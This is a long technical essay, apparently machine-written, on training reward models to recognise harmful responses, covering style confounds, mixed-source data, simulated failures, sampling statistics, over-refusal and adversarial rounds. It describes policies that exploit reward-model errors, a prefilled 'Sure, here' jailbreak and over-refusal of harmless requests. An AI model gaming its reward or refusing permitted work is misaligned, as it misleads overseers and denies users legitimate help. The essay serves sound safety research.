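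For each prompt, the researchers generated one response at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. They removed garbled text and kept responses that differed from one another. People and AI models labelled the results together, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately for some of the preference data. A labeller can then prefer one response for its detail and the other for its safety.

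*BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from a sibling project, gives an idea of how common harmful answers are with such models. In its larger release, labellers marked 55% of the answers as unsafe. At that rate, up to 49% of random pairs would contain one safe and one unsafe answer.

Even with many harmful answers in the data, the comparisons were not easy to label. Crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. This may be partly because many pairs contained two harmful or two harmless answers. A developer who mainly wants to train the reward model to score harmful answers below harmless ones could use the safety labels to find pairs with one of each, and spend less on the rest.

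### When style gives the harm away

Suppose a developer pairs the policy's polished refusals with an older model's instructions for forcing a lock, which are full of short, clumsy sentences. People always prefer the refusal because the instructions are harmful, but the reward model could fit their choices equally well by penalising clumsy prose.

Let δ be the penalty for harm and γ the penalty for clumsiness. The two responses in every pair differ in both ways, so their score difference is always δ + γ. If people's choices imply a total of 2, then δ = 2 and γ = 0 fits the data as well as δ = 0 and γ = 2. Collecting 20,000 more pairs of this kind would measure the total more precisely but would not help divide it between δ and γ.

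The division depends on how the reward model represents the two features. In a linear model that starts from zero and learns by gradient descent, each feature's share of the penalty is proportional to the square of its size. If the clumsiness feature is twice as large as the harm feature, the penalties are γ = 1.6 for clumsiness and δ = 0.4 for harm.

Now the policy writes its own lock-forcing instructions in polished prose. The reward model deducts only 0.4 points for harm, so it predicts a 60% chance that people will prefer the refusal, when the true figure might be 88%. If it has also learned to add 1.2 points for detail, the harmful answer outscores the refusal by 0.8 points.

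A developer can separate the two penalties by adding pairs in which style doesn't predict harm. If both responses are clumsy, the score difference is δ. If the refusal is clumsy and the harmful answer is polished, the difference is δ − γ. The simplest way to get such pairs is to take both responses from the same model. In ARES, the attacking model wrote both the safe and the harmful response, which removes this cue.

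Style can mislead reward models. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give an example in which one reward model scored a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48 and a longer explanation that confused two concepts in quantum physics at 4.66.

For harmful requests, one benchmark pairs a refusal by GPT-4o with a harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model. GPT-4o then rewrites each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings or lists. Comparing every version of the refusal with every version of the harmful answer gives nine comparisons per prompt, including three in which the harmful answer has the more favoured style.

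Even the leading reward models averaged only 46.6% accuracy across chat, safety, maths and code when the worse response had the more favoured style, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. The figure combines four subjects and concerns models from 2024, so it isn't an estimate of how often current reward models overlook harm. As a remedy, a developer could rewrite borrowed responses in several styles and use them for training as well as testing, after checking that the rewriting model hasn't removed the harm.

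### What happens when sources are mixed

The main experiment on mixed sources, in *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used direct preference optimisation, with no separate reward model. The researchers trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs from several sources, using 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested each model on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o gave the highest harmfulness rating, averaged over the six models.

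| Preferred response | Rejected response | Harmful responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred response | The model's own | 57% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| The dataset's preferred response | The dataset's rejected response | 26% |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14% |

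The rows with 22% and 14% give a fairer comparison of mixed and unmixed sources, because in both a reward model chose the best and worst responses. In the first three rows, the model's own response was labelled worse because of where it came from, even if it was a perfectly safe refusal. The fairer comparison suggests that mixing sources does less damage than the first three rows seem to show.

Training on the dataset's original pairs, in which neither response came from the model being trained, gave much better results than pairing the dataset's preferred response with the model's own. Results may therefore suffer more when the two responses come from different sources than when both are far from the policy.

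Wang and colleagues found further signs that training had relied on a shortcut. When they paired GPT-4o's responses with a model's own, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly. They tried to find the cue by changing one set of pairs that had led to 51% harmful responses. The rate was 49% after they matched average length, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt. None of these obvious features explained the problem, so a developer can't assume that matching length and removing formatting will fix it.

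Easy separation doesn't prove that a cue is false, because a classifier could probably distinguish refusals from bomb instructions even if the same model wrote both. A better test is to have the reward model score harmless answers from both sources. If it consistently scores the older model's soup recipes below equally good recipes from the policy, it has learned something about the source. The developer should also keep some of the policy's own harmful responses, from red-teaming or diverse sampling, and check that the reward model scores them below refusals.

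### Imagined failures

Sampling harmful behaviour is sometimes too dangerous, as when a robot would have to drive off a cliff to show that cliffs are bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose having people judge imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. The developer collects examples of behaviour in the environment and trains a model to predict what happens after each action.
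2. An optimiser uses this model to create imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.
3. People label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The developer trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels and returns to step 2.
5. Once the reward model seems reliable, an agent uses it to plan its actions in the real environment.

The reward model here learns from labels on single steps, not comparisons. The optimiser in step 2 maximises

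J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where τ is a trajectory, J is the acquisition function and p measures how realistic the trajectory is. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. They looked for trajectories on which the ensemble disagreed, trajectories with very high predicted reward, trajectories with very low predicted reward, and trajectories unlike those already labelled.

Asking labellers about states with high predicted rewards can reveal confident errors that ensemble disagreement misses. In a navigation task, all the good states in the early reward model's training data were up and to the right of the starting point, so the model wrongly predicted that going past the goal into the far corner would earn even more reward than reaching it. The optimiser therefore generated queries about that corner, and the labels corrected the mistake before any agent could exploit it.

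The researchers tested the method with simulated users on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, a dot had to reach a goal without entering a trap. The dot started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. With the two baselines, the simulated users could give feedback only on behaviour that occurred in the training environment, either from an agent that maximised the current reward model or from random actions.

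ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap, even though ReQueST visited no unsafe states while learning the reward. The baselines' reward models detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

But the task strongly favoured ReQueST. A position was two numbers, the researchers supplied the movement rule instead of learning it, and a query could place the dot anywhere on the map. They also chose a starting point for training from which the baselines would rarely reach the trap. When they tested the digit and navigation reward models under training conditions, the baselines did as well as ReQueST or better. Imagined behaviour is most useful when the agent will later face situations that training doesn't contain.

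Car racing was a harder test because the states were images. ReQueST again beat both baselines, and leaving out the queries with low predicted reward hurt its performance most, because driving off the road was otherwise rare in the data. Unrealistic queries were useful in the navigation task, but in car racing ReQueST did best when every trajectory was kept consistent with the learned model. Without this constraint, the images could become too strange for a person to judge.

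### Real people and a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. An agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge in one task, and without touching blocks that controlled its reward in another. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to collect data for the environment model. The reward model needed only 10 hours of human feedback, which a contractor gave by watching clips generated by the environment model and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

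In the cliff task, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of the ReQueST falls were contractors' mistakes during exploration. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge, but it collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

The researchers then removed every exploration that included an unsafe state, retrained the environment model and collected new feedback. The agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to avoid falling without an example of a fall because contractors had given low rewards for getting close to the edge.

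This depends on there being visible warning signs before the harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens. They suggest training with plastic cups and hoping that what the robot learns carries over to porcelain ones. In text, warning signs often precede insults, but they don't precede a fatal dose of medicine.

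A simulator makes rare events safe to observe, but they are also rare in randomly imagined behaviour, so the developer still has to search for them. In a version where people labelled only good, neutral and unsafe moments, about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten. The resulting agents collected barely one apple each.

### Text and tool calls

When the trajectory is a single text response, generating a hypothetical harmful response means writing a real one. The text can upset the person who labels it, but it doesn't hurt anyone else unless someone uses it. For text, a method like ReQueST would therefore help mainly by finding responses that expose the reward model's errors, rather than by making sampling safer.

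Reddy and colleagues optimised trajectories through many small adjustments, which is difficult with text. A developer could instead generate many candidates and rank them by J + λ log p, where p is the policy's probability of writing the response. Averaging log p over the tokens keeps long responses from ranking low just because of their length. Suppose J is the predicted chance that people prefer a harmful candidate to a refusal. Candidate A has a J of 0.9 and an average log-probability of −2.5, while candidate B has a J of 0.7 and an average log-probability of −0.9.

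| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.66 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | B |

A larger λ favours B, which is closer to the policy's own writing. But a safe policy may give a low probability to the opening words of any harmful answer, even if it would give the rest a high probability once those words were in place. The effect of adding "Sure, here" to requests for Qwen3-32B suggests a few words can make a large difference. A developer should therefore also check the probability of the text after the opening, to avoid rejecting a realistic failure.

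Tool calls are closer to ReQueST's original purpose, because an agent can do real damage by sending an email or deleting a file. A language model could simulate the tools' outputs, so that people could label dangerous runs without the agent taking any real action. But unrealistic outputs may lead the agent to do things that it wouldn't do in a real system. Differences between replay and the live product caused most of the large errors in Williams and colleagues' forecasts, even though the replays started from real conversations.

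Small errors also accumulate over long runs. If each simulated reply has a 99% chance of being realistic, a run of 50 replies has only about a 61% chance of being realistic throughout, compared with 95% for a run of five. A developer could therefore start from the log of a real, harmless run and simulate only the last few steps, in which the agent might cause harm. People would then compare a harmful ending with a harmless one that has the same beginning, so the reward model would also have fewer differences in style to learn from.

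## What reward models learn from examples found by search

Searching for harm gives a reward model many more harmful examples than random comparisons would. But ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether it has learned from them, and the same data can lead it to penalise harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. There is little direct evidence that training on failures found by search corrects the failures that ordinary users run into.

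### Accuracy on random pairs

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training and report its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. If 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, about 0.02% of random pairs contain one harmful and one harmless response. A reward model that ranks all of those pairs wrongly therefore loses at most 0.02 percentage points of accuracy.

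No realistic test would detect this loss. With 10,000 test pairs and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.46 percentage points, more than twenty times the loss. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 points would take about 21 million labelled pairs.

The choice of test pairs affects a reward model's measured accuracy far more than its errors on harmful pairs do. The final reward model that Bai and colleagues trained was 74% accurate on comparisons from their first model, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from RLHF policies, because better responses are harder to tell apart. That is a spread of seven percentage points, whereas getting all the harmful pairs wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.02 points.

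A reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of how well the resulting policy performs, even when harm isn't the issue. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak correlation between the two in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. One likely reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's responses to the training prompts, which may differ greatly from the responses in a benchmark.

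A developer should report accuracy separately for each kind of harm, on pairs that contain one harmful and one harmless response. If the reward model ranks 300 such pairs without error, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on its error rate for similar pairs. This estimate doesn't cover harms that the search for test pairs didn't find.

### Whether rare errors matter

The fourth premise of the argument against random sampling was that the reward model must judge rare harmful outputs correctly, despite the objection that reinforcement learning seldom samples them.

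*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* provides some evidence for the objection. Plain accuracy predicted the policy's performance less well than accuracy measures that accounted for whether an error would damage training. But the experiments evaluated policies on only 500 prompts, so a harm with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 had very few chances to appear.

Reinforcement learning also samples far more responses than people read. Bai and colleagues used about 506,000 prompts in this stage, most of them written by a language model. If a policy answered each prompt once and 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful, the reward model would score about 50 harmful answers. If it scored them above refusals, training on each one would make similar answers more likely.

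Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and its size determines how far a mistake can spread. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds between two responses by

e^(d/λ),

where d is the difference between their scores.

Suppose the original policy refuses a request 99.99% of the time and otherwise gives harmful instructions, which the reward model scores 0.8 points above the refusal. With λ at 1, the share of harmful answers rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%. With λ at 0.1 it rises to 23%, and with λ at 0.05 to 99.9%. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. These figures describe the ideal policy, which real training moves towards but stops well before reaching.

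*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that mistakenly learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this error until training collapsed. Apologies are harmless, but a policy could exploit high scores for dangerous instructions in the same way.

New prompts can make rare outputs common without further training, as the 1,200-fold difference between GPT-5.4's two violence rates shows. The premise therefore holds for any developer who plans to train hard against the reward model or can't control what users ask. It is weaker if training is brief, the penalty is large and the prompts are predictable.

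### What low average error can guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a very bad policy. They measure how bad a policy is by its *regret*, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

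Suppose the true reward is 1 for refusing to explain how to force a lock and 0 for explaining it. Explanations make up 1 in 10,000 of the training data. A reward model that correctly scores refusals at 1 but scores explanations at 1.1 has an average error of only 0.00011. The policy that maximises the reward model's score always explains how to force the lock, so its regret is 1.

More training can remove the danger in principle. If the data give every possible response some probability, a small enough ε guarantees low regret. For a single prompt, the guarantee requires

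ε < L × (smallest probability of any response) / √2.

If L is 0.1 and the smallest probability is 1 in 10,000, ε must be below about 7 in a million. A language model can write so many different responses that the rarest has a probability far below 1 in 10,000, which makes the ε needed for the guarantee too small to achieve.

A version of the theorem covers RLHF with a KL penalty. It assumes that the original policy gives every response a positive probability and that, for every prompt, at least one bad response is unlikely enough. Comparisons sampled from that policy are then unsafe in this sense, whichever prompts the developer chooses. Red-teaming prompts alone can't provide the guarantee, because each prompt still has at least one rare bad response.

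Taking responses from elsewhere doesn't fully solve the problem either. Fluri and colleagues imagine harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If there are at least 1/ε such styles, and each could give rise to a bad policy that shares no responses with the others, no data distribution is safe. If ε is 1%, a hundred styles are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less.

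These are worst-case results, because a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits the data, including a model that training would never produce. A network that has learned to penalise lock-forcing instructions in plain English may well penalise them with cat emojis too. Fluri and colleagues rightly call their results weak evidence about current methods. The theorem still shows that a developer who relies on average error also relies on generalisation, and needs separate evidence for it.

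### How selection affects the fit

Choosing unusual pairs doesn't necessarily bias a reward model. If 88% of people prefer a refusal to a particular set of lock-forcing instructions, that percentage is the same whether the pair came from ordinary traffic or from a search. Suppose selection depends only on the prompt and the two responses, and the reward model is *well specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the right probability for every pair. Then fitting it to the selected comparisons without weights is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, provided the selected pairs cover all the relevant features.

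Selecting comparisons by their labels can distort the preferences a reward model learns. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest preference. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer response A and 40 prefer B, with 30 in each group preferring it only weakly. Discarding the weak preferences leaves 40 people, 30 of whom prefer A. This raises the apparent preference for A from 60% to 75%, and the estimated score difference from 0.41 to 1.10. Testing on held-back comparisons wouldn't reveal this if they had gone through the same filter.

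Selecting pairs by their label can also inflate the harm penalty. If a developer keeps every pair in which people chose the refusal but only half of those in which they chose the harmful response, the odds in favour of refusal double. The reward model then learns a penalty of 2.69 in log-odds when the true penalty is 2.

Even selection that ignores labels causes bias if the reward model is misspecified. Suppose a reward model has a single weight, for detail, and cannot recognise harm. People prefer the more detailed of two recipes 77% of the time, but prefer detailed harmful instructions to a refusal only 12% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons concern recipes, the weight on detail is about 1.2. If half of them concern harmful instructions, the weight falls to −0.23, and the model predicts that only 44% of people will prefer the more detailed recipe.

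Large reward models have far more features than this, so the effect should be weaker in them. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were much less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data, which fits this explanation.

### Converting scores from balanced data

Developers often train a classifier for rare harm on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Its scores then overstate how likely harm is in ordinary traffic. Fithian and Hastie (2013) explain in *Local case-control sampling* that keeping harmful examples with probability a₁ and harmless ones with probability a₀ multiplies the odds of harm by a₁/a₀, so dividing the classifier's odds by that ratio recovers the true odds.

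Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the developer keeps all the harmful outputs but only 1 in 999 of the harmless ones. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data. Dividing by 999 gives the odds in the original data, about 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%. An output needs a balanced score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

This correction assumes that the classifier is well specified. In an invented example from Fithian and Hastie, oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. If a model allows only one effect of oatmeal for everyone, its estimate depends on the sample. Oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4 in the full population, but to cut them by more than half in a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Balancing the sample gives more influence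 to people without a family history, and no single adjustment to the odds can undo that.

### Why full reweighting wastes the search

The general correction for uneven selection is to weight each example by the inverse of its selection probability. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the weighting removes the bias if the probabilities are right, but adds variance.

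Fully reweighting the comparisons to match ordinary traffic also undoes much of the enrichment. In the earlier screening example, about 80 of 5,080 comparisons paired a harmful response with a harmless one, compared with about one under random selection. After reweighting, those 80 pairs together have about as much influence on the loss as one ordinary comparison.

Pairs with an eightieth of the usual weight may barely change a real reward model, because it uses the same features for many purposes and developers often train it for a single pass through the data, as Bai and colleagues typically did. In an ideal model with a separate parameter for harm, the 80 pairs would still determine that parameter, however little weight they had. Full reweighting also optimises average fit on ordinary traffic, which errors about rare harm hardly affect.

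The extra variance can be severe. Suppose people label all the outputs that the screen flags and a sample of 5,000 from the 995,000 it rejects. Each output in the sample then counts 199 times. About 10% of the time, the sample includes one harmful output, which then has more influence than all 80 harmful outputs the screen caught combined.

For classifiers, *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) describes a less wasteful correction, which adjusts the predicted log-odds during fitting instead of weighting the examples. An example with a 1 in 199 chance of selection then needs an adjustment of ln 199, about 5.3, instead of a weight of 199.

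Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that when the model is well specified, an unweighted fit corrected afterwards is at least as precise as a weighted fit to the same data. The precision depends on the number of rare cases, not the total number of examples. When the features only weakly predict the rare class, Wang's formulas imply that keeping one harmless example for each harmful one doubles the variance compared with keeping them all, while keeping five adds only 20%. A developer therefore gains little from labelling hundreds of harmless outputs for each harmful one. Copying the harmful examples is no substitute for finding more, and can make the estimates less precise.

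Weighting is less predictable in neural networks. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that it helped simple models such as linear regression, but could be ineffective or harmful when training deep networks on small datasets. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights faded over repeated passes through the data if the network could fit all the training labels. A reward model trained for one pass on inconsistent human labels may not fit them all, so the weights could still matter.

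The sensible compromise is to train on the enriched data, weighting each kind of error by how much it matters, and to use the inverse-probability weights to estimate performance in ordinary traffic.

### Refusing harmless requests

A policy that learns too broadly from harmful examples may refuse harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Even a low rate affects many users. If about 1 response in 320 would otherwise be harmful, refusing 1% of harmless requests means about three needless refusals for every harmful response the policy could prevent.

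Anthropic's early policies refused too often, partly because the red-teaming data rarely contained a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues also noticed that their policy's harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. They partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

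Adding ordinary harmless data may not be enough to prevent over-refusal, because much of it looks nothing like the harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Phrases from those requests became triggers that led the models to refuse harmless requests too. Adding about 22,000 general instructions to the training data still left strong over-refusal. Replacing those instructions with 248 harmless examples built around the triggers gave a much better balance between safety and usefulness.

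These experiments fine-tuned policies directly, but the same remedy should help a reward model. If every training prompt that contains the word "kill" is a request for violence, the model can fit people's choices by penalising any helpful answer to such a prompt. Comparisons that pair a refusal with a useful answer to "How do I kill a frozen program?" would train the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same word. These comparisons are easy to collect because a screen's false positives include many such harmless requests.

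*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that when a request is ambiguous, a model should consider the unsafe interpretation without letting it determine the answer. Training a model to examine unsafe interpretations also made it more robust to attacks that supply the beginning of its reasoning. Labellers could compare several responses to an ambiguous request, instead of only a full answer and a refusal.

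### From searched-for failures to natural ones

A reward model can learn to reject the failures that red-teamers find and still miss the ones that ordinary users encounter. This is difficult to test. For example, three rounds of adversarial training produced no measurable change in how Redwood's injury classifier performed on ordinary text.

There is better evidence that what a reward model learns from one search transfers to examples found by another. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a few thousand conversations between people and other chatbots. The models gave significantly lower scores to responses that people had marked as harmful. But these conversations were adversarial too, so the result is little evidence of how the models would score responses in ordinary use.

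The same reward models did worse on subtle dishonesty. On a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest model was 86% accurate, but in three cases it confidently scored a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers was presented as the result of a web search and gave the wrong number of votes needed to win a US presidential election. Anthropic researchers had written that answer, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this may explain the error because the reward models had trained only on model-written responses.

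Research on other language tasks suggests that the benefits of adversarial data take many rounds of collection to appear. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), ordinary data improved accuracy faster at first, but the gains soon levelled off. After many rounds, models trained on adversarial data did better, especially when the researchers updated the model under attack after each round. Experts put together the test set, so the results don't show how the models would do on natural examples.

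Mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones may help. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) describes an earlier three-round project in which training on both original and adversarial examples improved results on the original test set. It also cites work in which the benefits depended on both the model used to collect the data and the model trained on it. A developer who reuses red-teaming data from an old policy should therefore check that it still helps.

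The most direct test of a reward model would use harmful responses that ordinary users encountered and reported, each paired with a safe response to the same prompt. User reports are biased towards harm that people notice, but they don't share the biases of the red team or the screen. If the reward model does much worse on these pairs than on red-teaming pairs, it has learned more about the kinds of examples the search finds than about what makes a response harmful.

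### Getting more from each harmful response

When harmful examples are scarce, a developer can try to learn more from each one. Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), proposed by Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), concentrates training on rejected responses that are hard to tell from the best one. Like direct preference optimisation, it trains the policy directly on the preference data, but it relies on an existing reward model to score the rejected responses.

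For each prompt, the method takes one preferred response and several rejected ones. It gives rejected response i a weight of

e^(γsᵢ) / Σ e^(γsⱼ),

where s is its score from that reward model and γ sets how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. If three rejected responses score 1, 0 and −2 and γ is 2, their weights are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. To save computation, the method draws one rejected response at random according to these weights and trains on it alongside the preferred one. A plausible medical answer with one wrong dose would therefore appear much more often than a crude insult. In the experiments, γ rose from −5 to 5 during training, so the model practised on easy cases first.

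Zou and colleagues prove that, with m prompts and n responses to each, the error in the fitted parameters is at most proportional to n/√m. The corresponding limit for a standard method that learns from full rankings is n²/√m. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. Both are upper limits, so the comparison doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller.

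They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding 100 generated responses per prompt. The main measure was the *reward margin*, which is how much training increased the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The table compares three versions of direct preference optimisation.

| Training method | Margin on HH-RLHF | Margin on PKU-SafeRLHF | Training time (hours) |
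|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | −0.80 | −6.85 | 168 |
| Pairs | 0.35 | −5.44 | 63 |
| Hard Preference Sampling | 2.72 | −5.36 | 64 |

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a margin of 2.72 means training typically multiplied the odds of the preferred response by about 15, compared with 1.4 for ordinary pairs. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, all three methods had negative margins, so training shifted the model towards the rejected responses. Hard Preference Sampling reduced that shift only slightly.

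Zou and colleagues interpret a larger margin as less harmful output, but the margin doesn't measure how many responses are harmful. Other measures showed smaller gains. Twenty people rated the new method's responses to 30 prompts 3.93 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.82 for responses from the method using ordinary pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a model judge preferred the new method's responses in 56% of cases and the ordinary method's in 11%, with the rest tied.

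The method also can't add information about a harm that the existing reward model doesn't detect. It is most useful once a search has found some harmful responses and people have confirmed them.

### Fewer failures in each round

Training on the failures from one search makes the next search less productive. Suppose each round makes 10,000 attempts, the first round finds 1,000 failures, and each round of training halves the search's success rate. The next three rounds would find 500, 250 and 125. The expected total stays below 2,000 however many rounds follow. Finding 1,000 failures in the sixth round would take 320,000 attempts.

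The fall can be steeper. ARES's success rate dropped from 63.5% to 4.3% after one repair. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* describes earlier work in which, over successive rounds, models trained on adversarial data became harder for people to fool than models trained on standard data. Each later failure may be more useful, though, because the earlier comparisons didn't prevent it.

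A developer can make the problem much worse by discarding old comparisons. If training reduces the share of harmful responses from 1% to 0.01%, the number of random comparisons that pair a harmful response with a harmless one falls from 1,980 to about 20 in 100,000. A new reward model trained only on the later comparisons has very little evidence about harm, and the policy trained against it could relearn behaviour that the first reward model had removed.

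Bai and colleagues avoided this in their helpfulness work by adding each new batch of comparisons to the existing data. They were also concerned that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. Earlier versions are also useful for harm data because they fail more often. But their failures may differ in style from the current policy's, so the data should also include safe responses from those versions.

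A falling success rate can also mean that the searchers have run out of ideas. If it drops from 40% to 4%, the developer can test this by bringing in people who haven't seen the earlier attacks. If the new searchers succeed 30% of the time, the policy has mostly learned to resist the old attacks, and there are still plenty of harmful responses to collect.
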